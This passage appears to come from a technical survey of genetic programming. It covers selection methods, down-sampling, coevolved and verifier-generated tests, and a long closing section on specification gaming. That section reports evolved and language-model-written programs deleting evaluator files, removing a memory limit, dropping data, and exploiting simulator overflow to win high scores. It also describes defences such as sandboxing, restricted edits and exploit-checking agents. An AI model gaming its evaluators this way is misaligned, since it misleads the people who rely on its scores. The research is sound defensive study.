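Lexicase selection filters the population again for every parent. A system could avoid this by calculating each program's chance of being selected as a parent, but calculating these chances exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (Ding, Pantridge and Spector, 2023) describes a method called plexicase that estimates them.

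Plexicase selection first excludes any program that isn't best on at least one case, and any that another program equals or beats on every case. For each case, it then divides the selection probability among the remaining programs with the lowest error, in proportion to the number of cases each is best on. A program's chance of being chosen as a parent is its average share over all the cases.

La Cava and colleagues work out the exact chances for a small population from Spector's original paper, which makes it possible to check the estimate:

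| Program | Errors on four cases | Sum | Tournament of two | Lexicase | Plexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 2, 2, 4, 2 | 10 | 28% | 25% | 20% |
| Q2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 10 | 28% | 0% | 4% |
| Q3 | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 11 | 12% | 33% | 32% |
| Q4 | 0, 2, 5, 5 | 12 | 4% | 21% | 20% |
| Q5 | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 10 | 28% | 21% | 25% |

The estimates are within about five percentage points. The largest qualitative difference is that lexicase never selects Q2, while plexicase gives it a small chance. Lexicase rules it out because Q2 ties for best on case 2 but loses to one of the programs it ties with on whichever case comes next.

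Ding and colleagues report that plexicase ran up to ten times faster than lexicase on program synthesis and solved problems about as well. But in Geiger and colleagues' 2024 comparison, the regression version of plexicase had a higher median error than epsilon-lexicase on all 13 synthetic problems when both used every case.

### Spector's case for particularity

Spector and colleagues think lexicase selection is an instance of a general principle they call particularity. They argue that an adaptive system should respond to the particular challenges it meets, and to all combinations of them, instead of averaging over them.

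The argument starts from the fact that a user often doesn't know how many kinds of challenge a set of cases contains, or how many cases belong to each. Averaging the results still fixes how much each kind counts. A single model may need that compromise, but a population doesn't, because different programs can work on different parts of the problem at the same time. Any group of cases may come first in a shuffle, so a program that is best on any one group can have children. The argument includes a comparison with biological selection, in which an animal has to survive only the dangers it meets.

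Lexicase has also had some reported success outside GP. One experiment used it to choose between partly trained copies of a neural network. For six of seven network designs, accuracy on a standard set of images was 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

The claim about "all the combinations" is too strong if taken literally. With 100 cases, a particular pair fills the first two places in one shuffle out of 4,950, and a particular group of five fills the first five places in one out of about 75 million. A run that chooses 1,000 parents in each of 300 generations makes 300,000 shuffles, so the pair would come first about 60 times and the group of five almost certainly never would. The real situation is better than this because cases that test the same ability can substitute for one another, but lexicase can select separately only for fairly small combinations.

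Spector and colleagues accept that strict particularity doesn't always help. Epsilon-lexicase relaxes it, as does a variant that averages errors within small batches of cases. They also acknowledge that the biological comparison is loose, because natural selection often favours generalists.

### Cost, redundancy, noise and small sets of cases

The computation lexicase needs grows quickly with the population. To choose N parents using T cases, it needs about TN² comparisons in the worst case, while tournament selection needs about TN operations, mostly to add up the errors. For 1,000 programs and 100 cases, that is 100 million against 100,000. Lexicase usually stops much earlier. In the specialists experiment, it almost never used more than a third of the cases, except on one problem. Epsilon-lexicase keeps more programs in the pool, so it tends to take longer.

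Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, argue that this extra computing time is hard to justify in symbolic regression. When each generation used only a tenth of the cases, tournament selection was about as accurate as epsilon-lexicase and took around 40% less time. When every case was used, tournament selection did significantly worse on two of the three synthetic functions, and its programs grew up to four times as large. They limit their conclusion to regression and cite other work in which lexicase stayed ahead on program synthesis. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) found a similar trade-off when comparing epsilon-lexicase with a tournament that also favours simple programs. Epsilon-lexicase was better on ten data sets and worse on two, but training took significantly longer.

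Redundant cases distort lexicase too. If the user included case 1 of the first example eight times and the other two cases once each, lexicase would choose P2 as the parent 80% of the time, and P3 and P4 10% of the time each. Tournaments of seven would choose P3 or P4 less than 1% of the time in total. Lexicase keeps minority cases from losing all influence, but a user who wants freezing days to count as much as mild ones still has to balance the set.

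A single wrong desired output does limited damage. With the typing error from the toy run (10 instead of 1 at x = 0), the bad case would come first in one shuffle out of 21, so about 5% of selections would go to whichever program came closest to the wrong answer. When any other case came first, the correct formula would win unless another program matched it on that case. Ordinary lexicase has a more serious problem if every output is noisy, because the best program on any one case may only have matched the noise. The margin in epsilon-lexicase makes this less likely. In the 2025 experiments, which added noise at several levels, epsilon-lexicase kept its advantage over tournament selection on the same two functions when both used all the cases.

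Lexicase selection is least suitable when there are very few cases. If no programs tie, it can choose at most one program per case, so with three cases the entire next generation descends from at most three parents. The artificial ant problem has only one case, so lexicase would always choose the ant that had eaten the most pellets, while tournament selection could also choose others.

The user can sometimes create more cases by splitting up a program's behaviour. Spector and colleagues suggest having a neural network learn useful features of a robot's behaviour, such as its speed or its distance from the nearest wall, and then selecting on each feature separately. For the ant, each of the 89 pellets could be a pass-or-fail case, but this might not help much. An ant usually reaches the later pellets by following the trail past the earlier ones, so the same few ants would do best on many of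 the cases.

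## Changing the cases while evolution runs

The selection methods described so far work with a fixed set of fitness cases, but a GP system can also change the set during a run. It can score programs on a small, changing subset of a large set, breed new test inputs that the current programs get wrong, or add any input on which a verifier shows that a candidate fails.

### Scoring on part of the set

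Using fewer cases per generation lets a run score more programs with the same amount of computation. In *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, Boldi, Briesch and colleagues (2023) allowed each run 60 million program executions, which is enough for 300 generations with 1,000 programs and 200 cases. If the system draws a random 20 of the 200 cases in each generation, it can score ten times as many programs, either by running for 3,000 generations or by running 10,000 programs for 300 generations.

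In random down-sampling, the system draws a new random subset of the cases in every generation. If it draws 20 of 200 cases each time, a given case has a 65% chance of appearing within ten generations and a 96% chance within 30. Using the same 20 cases for the whole run would save as much computation, but the other 180 would have no influence on evolution. Geiger and colleagues cite studies in which random down-sampling helped lexicase selection solve more problems in program synthesis and symbolic regression.

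In 1994, Gathercole and Ross proposed a less random method called dynamic subset selection. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) explains that it favours hard cases and cases that have not been used for many generations. The programs are therefore tested more often on the cases they get wrong, and no case is left out for long. One drawback is that a case with a wrong desired output looks like a hard case. In the toy run, the mistyped case at x = 0 would keep being selected for as long as the programs gave the correct output instead of the mistyped one.

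### What a random sample can lose

Lexicase selection filters the population on one case at a time, so it can reward a specialist only if the sample includes a case that the specialist is good at. Suppose 3 of 200 cases test an empty list and only one program handles empty lists. A random sample of 20 leaves out all three cases 73% of the time. The program then has to compete on other cases, where it may do badly, and its one useful piece of code can vanish from the population. *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which down-sampling made lexicase worse at preserving specialists, although there was no evidence that it reduced the variety of the population as a whole.

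How much random sampling of cases helps depends on the problem. Boldi and colleagues ran PushGP, a system that evolves programs in a language designed for GP, 100 times on each of eight programming exercises. A run succeeded if its program passed all 200 cases and 1,000 unseen ones. On Fizz Buzz, which involves multiples of 3 and 5, 13 runs succeeded using every case and 64 succeeded using random samples of 10 cases. On Count Odds, where the program must count the odd numbers in a list, 24 runs succeeded using every case and 25 using samples, even though the runs with samples had 20 times as many generations. They suggest that random samples sometimes leave out important cases, which would cancel the benefit of the longer search.

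Making the changes less abrupt doesn't seem to help. *The Environmental Discontinuity Hypothesis for Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2022) tested one method that replaced only one case each generation, and another that split the cases into separate samples and used each for one generation. Neither did significantly better than drawing a fresh random sample each generation.

### Choosing cases that separate the programs

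Boldi and colleagues tried to fill the sample with cases that measure different abilities. They define the distance between two cases as the number of programs that solve one but not the other. Their method, informed down-sampling, starts with a random case. It then repeatedly adds the case that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the sample. Here is their example with five cases and six programs, A to F:

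| Case | Programs that solve it | Distance from case 1 | Distance from case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, D, E | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | A, B, E, F | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | A, C, D, F | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | B, E, F | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | B, D, E | 0 | 5 |

If the sample starts with case 1, case 3 comes next because it is the farthest away. Case 2 is then at a distance of 3 from its nearest neighbour in the sample, case 4 at a distance of 2 and case 5 at a distance of 0, so case 2 completes a sample of three. Case 5 would have added nothing, because the same programs solve both it and case 1.

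Calculating exact distances would require running every program on every case, which would cancel the saving. Boldi and colleagues estimated the distances by running only 10 of the 1,000 programs on the full set, in some versions once every 10 or 100 generations. With 20 cases per sample and new estimates in every generation, a run still had 2,752 generations, compared with 3,000 without them.

With samples of 10 cases, the best version of informed sampling succeeded in all 100 runs on Count Odds and 95 on Fizz Buzz. But random sampling was significantly better on one of the eight problems, where programs from informed runs did no worse on the training cases but failed more often on unseen ones. The advantage of informed sampling was also much smaller in a second GP system, where only one informed setting on one problem was significantly better than random sampling (57 successes against 39).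 The method looks promising for PushGP, but it is worth testing in another system before relying on it there.

With any kind of down-sampling, a perfect score on the sample is not enough to end a run, because a program that passes 20 sampled cases may fail some of the other 180. Boldi and colleagues let each run use its full budget and then looked for a program that passed all 200. When a program passes its sample, a user who wants to stop early can run it on the remaining cases, which takes only 180 more executions.

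### Tests that evolve against the programs

Down-sampling can only use cases the user has already written. Coevolution creates new ones by evolving a population of tests alongside the programs and rewarding the tests that the programs fail.

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used coevolution to look for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the values in two positions if they are in the wrong order. For three values, comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts every input. Without the last comparison, the network turns 110 into 101 but still sorts the other seven strings of three zeros and ones. A random string would expose the mistake only one time in eight. If the tests also evolve and are rewarded when networks fail them, 110 would soon become common.

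A network that sorts every string of zeros and ones also sorts any other input, so 65,536 tests are enough to fully check a network with 16 inputs. In the 1960s, researchers reduced the smallest known network of this size from 65 comparisons to 60. Hillis evolved populations of 65,536 networks, each with between 60 and 120 comparisons, for up to 5,000 generations, and the best result had 65 comparisons. The population tended to settle on a few designs and stop improving. After the first few generations, nearly all the still-competitive networks sorted most of the test inputs correctly, so those tests hardly helped to rank them.

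Hillis then gave the tests their own population, in which each member was a group of 10 to 20 inputs. Networks and test groups occupied the same grid, and each network was run on the tests at its own location. A test group's score was the number of its inputs that the network failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it multiplied, which made it harder for a flawed design to dominate the population.

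| Source of the network | Comparisons for 16 inputs |
|---|---|
| Evolution without evolving tests | 65 |
| Evolution with evolving tests | 61 |
| Best known network at the time | 60 |

Hillis reports that runs with evolving tests were consistently better and faster, but he gives only the best network from each method. He also tried changing the tests over time without evolving them but doesn't report the results, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required coevolution. He also gave the networks a head start by supplying the 32 comparisons that most of the smallest known networks begin with.

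Arcuri and Yao (2007), in *Coevolving programs and unit tests from their specification*, applied the same idea to more general programs. A program gains fitness for each unit test it passes, and a test gains fitness for each program that fails it. They reported success on four problems. In *Co-evolutionary automatic programming for software development* (2014), they reported success on seven, including sorting a list, finding its median and classifying triangles. Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, shows why the tests need to change with an example in which a simple, incorrect program passes every test in a set for the triangle problem. With coevolution, any new triangle that this program misclassifies would gain fitness.

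### When the competition stops helping

Coevolving populations of programs and tests can cycle. Suppose some programs handle only negative numbers and others only positive ones. While the first group is common, tests with positive inputs do best, because most programs fail them, and they multiply. Programs for positive numbers then take over, tests with negative inputs spread, and the first group becomes common again. Both populations keep adapting, but no program evolves to handle both kinds of number.

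The scores don't reveal this cycle, because they only measure success against the current opponents. A user can detect it by regularly running the best programs on a fixed set of cases not used for selection. Keeping some old tests in the evolving set makes a cycle less likely, since programs then lose points for failing tests that earlier ones passed.

Another failure occurs when one side becomes too strong. If every program fails every test, or every program passes every test, all the programs have the same score and so do all the tests. Selection is then random on both sides, which researchers call disengagement.

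*Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making the tests less aggressive, by analogy with parasites that do only moderate harm to their hosts. For example, a test can score highest when it defeats most programs but not all. If 80 of 100 programs fail a test, the results still separate them from the 20 that pass, which is impossible when all 100 fail. The method helped in a simple model, and experiments with sorting networks suggested it could also help on practical problems.

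### Counterexamples from a verifier

Evolving tests may never hit the one input on which a program fails. If the user can write a formal specification, a solver can search for such an input directly. Błądek, Krawiec and Swan (2018), in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, turn these inputs into fitness cases. In each generation, their system does the following:

1. Run every program on the tests collected so far and count how many it passes.
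2. Send the programs that pass enough of them to the solver, which looks for an input on which the program violates the specification.
3. If the solver proves that there is no such input, return the program and end the run.
4. Otherwise, add each input it finds to the tests.

Suppose the goal is a program that returns the larger of two integers, x and y. The specification requires the output to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. A candidate that returns x if y ≥ x, and y otherwise, always gives the smaller number. The solver might find x = −1 and y = 0, for which the candidate returns −1 instead of 0. A test with two equal numbers would not expose the mistake.

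The solver only determines whether a program is right or wrong, so the graded score has to come from the collected tests. There are no tests at the start, so every program ties and the first parents are chosen at random. Each new counterexample can then separate programs that previously tied.

Błądek and colleagues let the user set the fraction of collected tests a program must pass before the system sends it to the solver for verification. With a threshold of 75% and eight tests, for example, a program must pass at least six. Requiring a program to pass every test would screen out programs that are certainly wrong, but they found that one very difficult test can then keep all programs from reaching the solver for many generations. The system collects no new tests in the meantime, which early in a run leaves very few tests to guide selection. Verifying every program avoids this problem but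 takes a lot of computation.

They tried the method on 24 problems involving integers or text and report that it could "reliably synthesize provably correct programs" in both areas. It took longer than two exact synthesis methods but produced smaller programs.

*Second-Order Propositional Satisfiability* (2014) described a loop similar to the one Błądek and colleagues first published in 2017, with GP as one of three ways to generate candidates. Błądek and colleagues believed that their approach was the first in GP to use counterexamples from formal verification. In the 2014 loop, a program's fitness was the number of collected inputs on which it met the specification. *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020) extends the use of counterexamples to controllers. GP proposes a controller together with a mathematical function that would prove it meets its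 specification, and counterexamples from a solver help to refine both.

The guarantee is available only when a solver can handle the problem. Katz and Peled note that existing model checkers often cannot verify that a sorting program works for lists of every length. For such problems, Katz and Peled check a program exhaustively at particular sizes and accept it once it has passed enough checks. Passing these checks is good evidence that the program works at other sizes, but not a proof.

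### Who supplies the right output?

A new input is useful as a fitness case only if the evaluator can tell whether a program's output is right. Down-sampling meets this condition because the user has already supplied the correct outputs. Hillis could easily check whether a list was sorted correctly. Arcuri and Yao relied on a formal specification, as did Błądek and colleagues.

Even a complete specification may allow several correct outputs for the same input. If it requires only that the output be positive, 1 and 2 are equally correct, and a system that stored 1 as the desired output would wrongly fail a program that returned 2. Błądek and colleagues use the solver to check whether an input has more than one correct output. If it has only one, the solver calculates it and the pair becomes an ordinary fitness case. Otherwise, the system has to send each program's output on that input to the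 solver, which is much slower. The system also needs the solver to check a rule such as f(x, y + 1) = f(x, y) + 1, because no single pair of input and output can show whether a program obeys it.

Most users don't have a formal specification. They may have an older program that they trust, or they can ask an expert. An expert who takes a minute per answer could label 200 fixed cases in under three and a half hours, but coevolution can easily produce thousands of new inputs. A language model can write tests much faster, but some of its answers will be wrong.

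### Using tests that may be wrong

Wrong tests can do more harm than no tests. AgentCoder, a system in which language models write both code and tests, treats the generated tests as correct. In the experiments reported in *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026), it solved 52.1% of a set of programming problems with the model GPT-OSS-120b. Asking the same model directly for a program solved 57.5%. Silva and Perera attribute the difference to faulty tests that made the system change code that was already right.

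Silva and Perera's own system, BACE, evolves a population of programs and a population of tests, with a language model writing the variants. Each program and test has a *belief*, the estimated probability that it is correct, which starts at 20%. The only fully trusted tests are the one to three examples in the problem statement, called anchors.

If t is the belief in a test, passing it multiplies the odds that a program is correct by

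[t + α(1 − t)] / [βt + γ(1 − t)],

and failing it multiplies them by

[(1 − α)(1 − t)] / [(1 − β)t + (1 − γ)(1 − t)].

α is the chance that a correct program passes a wrong test, β is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and γ is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. BACE sets α, β and γ to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 for generated tests, and to 0, 0.2 and 0 for anchors. The table shows how one result would change the belief in a new program, leaving out a learning rate that can make the changes smaller.

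| Test | Belief in the program after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Generated test with 20% belief | 23% | 19% |
| Generated test with 90% belief | 53% | 3% |
| Anchor | 56% | 0% |

A new test therefore has almost no effect until belief in it rises, which happens when programs that are probably right pass it. If belief in a program is below about 5%, its passing a test lowers belief in that test. To keep errors in one population from reinforcing errors in the other, BACE updates the programs on the anchors first, then uses them to evaluate the tests. It also evolves only one population at a time, which is meant to prevent cycling.

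Two programs that pass and fail exactly the same tests may share a mistake, so BACE looks for an input on which their outputs differ. It then adds two tests with that input, one for each output. If the problem has a single right answer, at least one of these tests is wrong, and BACE relies on later belief updates to eliminate any wrong tests.

Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and averaged three runs. With GPT-OSS-120b, it solved 72.5%, compared with 67.5% for CodeSIM, the strongest competing system, which doesn't generate tests at all. The margins were 2.5 percentage points with GPT-5-Mini and 5.4 with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7b. They also added the parts of BACE one at a time on the 37 hardest problems, again with GPT-OSS-120b:

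| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ask for one program | 26.1% |
| Generate several and filter with anchors | 29.7% |
| Generate several and also use fixed generated tests | 33.3% |
| Evolve programs using anchors | 41.4% |
| Evolve programs using anchors and fixed generated tests | 44.1% |
| Evolve programs and tests (BACE) | 49.6% |

Evolving the tests raised the success rate by 5.5 percentage points, or about two of the 37 problems. This is weak evidence that evolving the tests was worthwhile, because there were only three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points between them. The evidence for evolving the programs is stronger, since doing so with anchors alone raised the success rate from 29.7% to 41.4%.

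BACE also depends heavily on its few trusted examples. If the language model misreads a problem, it may write programs and tests that contain the same mistake. Unless a trusted example exposes the mistake, each will increase the belief that the other is correct. Silva and Perera argue that correct programs and tests agree more readily than wrong ones, because there are many different ways to be wrong. That seems reasonable when mistakes are scattered, but less so when one model writes everything from the same ambiguous description. Another example that the user has checked by hand may then be more useful than many generated tests.

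## How evolved programs score well without doing the job

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to maximise it. Selection makes a fitness function less reliable in the same way, even though programs don't intend to maximise it. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 does the job and gets a perfect score, while one in 100 gets a perfect score through a flaw in the tests. Only 1.1% of candidates pass, so the tests look strict, but ten of every eleven that pass exploit the flaw.

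Exploits can easily outnumber real solutions, because exploiting a loophole often takes less code than doing the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) makes this point in a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and other designs. The right repair depends on which part of the specification was at fault, and this differs from case to case.

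### A check that leaves something out

GenProg is a GP system that repairs faulty programs, and its fitness function counts the tests a candidate passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a buggy sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved program skipped the sorting code and always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order.

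The tests didn't require the output to contain the numbers from the input. It takes more than one extra check to say this properly, as the input [3, 1, 1, 2] shows:

| Output | In order? | Same length as input? | Same values, ignoring repeats? | Right number of each value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 2, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
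| [1, 1, 2, 3] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A user who added only the length check would still accept a list of zeros. Comparing the output with the stored answer [1, 1, 2, 3] would have rejected all three wrong outputs. Wrong outputs could pass because the tests checked a property of the answer instead of the answer itself.

### An evaluator within a program's reach

In another experiment with GenProg, the desired outputs were in text files, and a program scored better the less its output differed from them. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. The researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the evaluator gave a perfect score whenever the files were missing. Every other program in the population then got a perfect score too, so selection could no longer distinguish between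 them.

This exploit worked only because programs could delete the files and the evaluator treated a missing answer as a match. Fixing only the evaluator would still let one program ruin the run by deleting the files, leaving nothing to compare the other programs with. Making the files read-only prevents the deletion, and stopping the run with an error when a file is missing also covers accidents such as a disk fault.

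### A measure that stands in for the real aim

A third GenProg project limited each program's processor time to prevent runaway computation, and programs evolved that slept forever. A sleeping program does no computing, so it never reaches the limit, but it holds up the run just as an endless loop would. Lehman and colleagues report only that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs in all three projects. In this case, a limit on elapsed time would stop both sleeping programs and endless loops. It would also stop some good programs when the machine was busy, so it should be fairly long.

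Peter Krcah had a similar problem when he evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that didn't move at all. Krcah then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose almost tenfold. When he watched these creatures, he saw that they were long poles with a heavy head at the top. They toppled over and swung their feet into the air. The new measure no longer rewarded creatures just for being tall, but it still didn't require a jump. Scoring the height of the lowest part of the body at each moment would have been closer to what he wanted.

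### A pattern in the tests

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which were which in every generation so that no network could inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by eating every second object. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem, because a network that alternates is then right only about half the time. A GP program that keeps its memory from one fitness case to the next could exploit the order of the cases in the same way.

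Charles Ofria, who was studying self-replicating programs, needed three attempts to remove an exploit of this kind. He wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

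Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and, if it passed, could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

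### A flaw in the simulator

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Programs scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some programs created a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, so it calculated no stress.

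The collection doesn't describe how Feldt fixed the problem. A check that rejected any force above a plausible limit would have exposed it. Feldt later developed ways to use evolution deliberately to look for software bugs.

Other simulators and games had flaws that evolution exposed in much the same way:

| Task | What evolved | Why it scored well | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming creatures | rapid twitching of small body parts | errors in the physics calculation supplied free energy | corrected simulator |
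| Walking soft robots | bodies of a few cells that vibrated along the ground | small bodies got longer time steps, so cells sank into the ground and the simulator pushed them out | larger minimum size, smaller time steps, more damping |
| Game robots that had to go around walls | a wiggle that carried them up the walls | a bug in the game engine | corrected bug |
| Five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | an opening move extremely far away | opposing programs expanded the board, ran out of memory and crashed | none described |
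| The Atari game Q*bert | a sequence of moves that made the points pile up without end | an unknown bug in the game; the record rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million | none described |

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An evolved design can be useless even when the simulator is accurate. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a set of lenses that performed twice as well as designs from an earlier, non-evolutionary search. The set met all the formal requirements, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. The specification had no maximum thickness, presumably because no lens designer would have considered such a lens. A limit is easy to add once someone has seen the result.

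That isn't always enough. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, and the next search found another arrangement that scored extremely well but violated a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration. In a third case, Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The rock layouts their search produced scored very well on a criterion that geologists commonly use, but an expert dismissed them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

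An expert can often recognise a ridiculous answer without being able to list in advance everything that would make one ridiculous. In such cases, showing an expert an early result is likely to be more productive than trying to write a complete specification first.

### What the anecdotes can show

The three GenProg cases and the aircraft brakes used GP. The food-and-poison networks came from evolving neural networks, the lens from evolution strategies, which adjust lists of numbers, and the carbon atoms from a genetic algorithm. None of the cases in the table of simulator flaws used GP. Ofria's programs competed to reproduce and had no explicit fitness function. The same explanation covers all of these methods, because each keeps whatever survives selection. But exploits have more ways to arise in GP, especially when programs can use the operating system, because a program can do things that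 a list of lens dimensions can't, such as deleting a file or sleeping.

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 as a collection of "greatest hits". Many of the 32 aren't exploits but legitimate solutions that surprised the researchers, or parallels with biology. The collection is good evidence that exploits happen and that they take many forms. It can't show how often they happen, because nobody counted the runs without one. The selection could mislead in either direction, since the call attracted striking stories but couldn't attract exploits that nobody had noticed. Lehman and colleagues believe that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the field's most common surprise, but they offer this as a judgement, not a measurement. (For GenProg, later researchers did count how many of its repairs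 were correct.)

A suspicious result can also be genuine. When Babak Hodjat tested a GP system called EC-Star on a multiplexer problem, it produced solutions with seemingly too few rules to work. Expecting to find a bug in the fitness calculation, the experimenters ran one solution on every possible input, and every answer was right. The solution relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules, so it needed fewer of them. Like a formula that depends on protected division, it would need changes to run outside that system.

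### The same flaws when a language model writes the programs

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to evolve solutions to ten problems in computer systems research. One problem was to spread the work of a large AI model evenly over several processors. Some of the model's many parts, called experts, are much busier than others. The score combined the balancing program's speed with a balance factor, the average load per processor divided by the largest load.

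One program achieved a high balance factor by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which made the rest easier to balance. If only four equally busy experts counted and each had one of four processors to itself, the factor would be a perfect 1. Like the tests that accepted an empty list, the score didn't require the program to handle all of its input. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

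Two other exploits arose when the language model could rewrite a whole file. In a problem called Prism, which places AI models on processors as cheaply as possible, a program deleted the variable that held the memory limit. It then caught and ignored the resulting error, so the limit no longer applied. In Cloudcast, where programs plan how to copy data between cloud providers, the language model was supposed to change only the function that finds routes. Instead, one program left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%.

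The search can accept only small replacements within a marked section of the file instead of whole-file rewrites. The memory limit can then be placed outside that section, where the language model can't change it. Cheng and colleagues report that whole-file rewrites made exploits significantly more frequent and more subtle, but they give no counts, so the size of the difference is unclear. They recommend starting with restricted edits and allowing rewrites only if the search needs more varied programs. Before allowing rewrites, they recommend removing any code from the file that doesn't need to evolve.

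This protection works only if the software rejects edits outside the marked section. OpenEvolve, one of the systems that Cheng and colleagues used, doesn't enforce its markers when it applies small edits, and its default prompt doesn't mention them to the language model, according to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). The programs in that project decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in a limited memory. Two exploits evolved because the evaluator didn't enforce a rule about the programs' output. One was possible because the evaluator never checked that the number of items kept matched the memory available, and the researchers added this check. After the other exploit, they discarded a program from iteration 1,264 of a long run and reported the one from iteration 1,073 instead. They acknowledge that with a single run they can't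 tell whether its success was more than luck.

### Keeping the score out of the program's hands

An evaluator can overwrite a change instead of preventing it. In *Progress over Points* (2025), the candidate programs are meant to train a small language model to a required level of error as quickly as possible. The language model that writes these programs may change any part of the code, including the formula that measures the error. The evaluator therefore inserts its own formula, training data, test data and text length when the program runs.

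A similar repair would have helped with Cloudcast, which had a second flaw. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) describes an audit of the evaluators for five tasks. The Cloudcast evaluator calculated a plan's price from connection data that the program itself supplied, so a plan could pass every coverage check and still be priced at a fraction of its true cost. Rerunning the program gave the same false price, and only a comparison with the real network exposed it.

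Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a problem of scheduling database transactions, the 69 best programs were all versions of one exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Exploits can also produce plausible scores. One led the results for a search method on Cloudcast, and removing it lowered the method's figure only from 1.08 to 1.05. The audit found that storing one extra number for each program, the share of the task it covered, would have avoided the need to rerun the programs.

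Isolating evolved programs protects the answers and the evaluator's files. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a system for evolving machine-learning programs that stores the correct answers in a private folder and runs each program in its own workspace. A program that deletes every file it can reach therefore does little harm. But isolation doesn't help if a trivial rule gets a good score or the public data give away the answers, so the system also uses a language model to filter out tasks with these faults.

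### A checker that bars exploits from breeding

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) added a separate check to a system called Vesper. After the evaluator scores a program, a second language-model agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper doesn't allow flagged programs to become parents, so an exploit can't spread, however high its score.

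They tested this on one problem, fitting 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of 2.6358. Each setup had two runs and the same limit on how much text the language models could read and write. The table shows the runs in which the agents could not consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model that wrote the programs | Checker | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Highest score recorded | Best valid score |
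|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | on | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | off | 452 | not checked | above 10,000,000,000 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | on | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | off | 110 | not checked | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

The score above ten billion must be an exploit. The circles' areas can't add up to more than 1, so 26 radii can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. In the runs without the checker, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3 before reporting the best result. It was the same as with the checker, which had used enough of the budget to reduce the number of programs by a quarter. With the database, the best valid score was lower with the checker (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). These figures don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that the checker improved results for the stronger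 model.

For this problem, an upper limit of 2.88 in the evaluator would have excluded the impossible scores from selection with almost no extra work. That limit wouldn't catch an exploit that scored 2.7, and many problems have no known maximum score, so a checker that reads the code could still be useful elsewhere.

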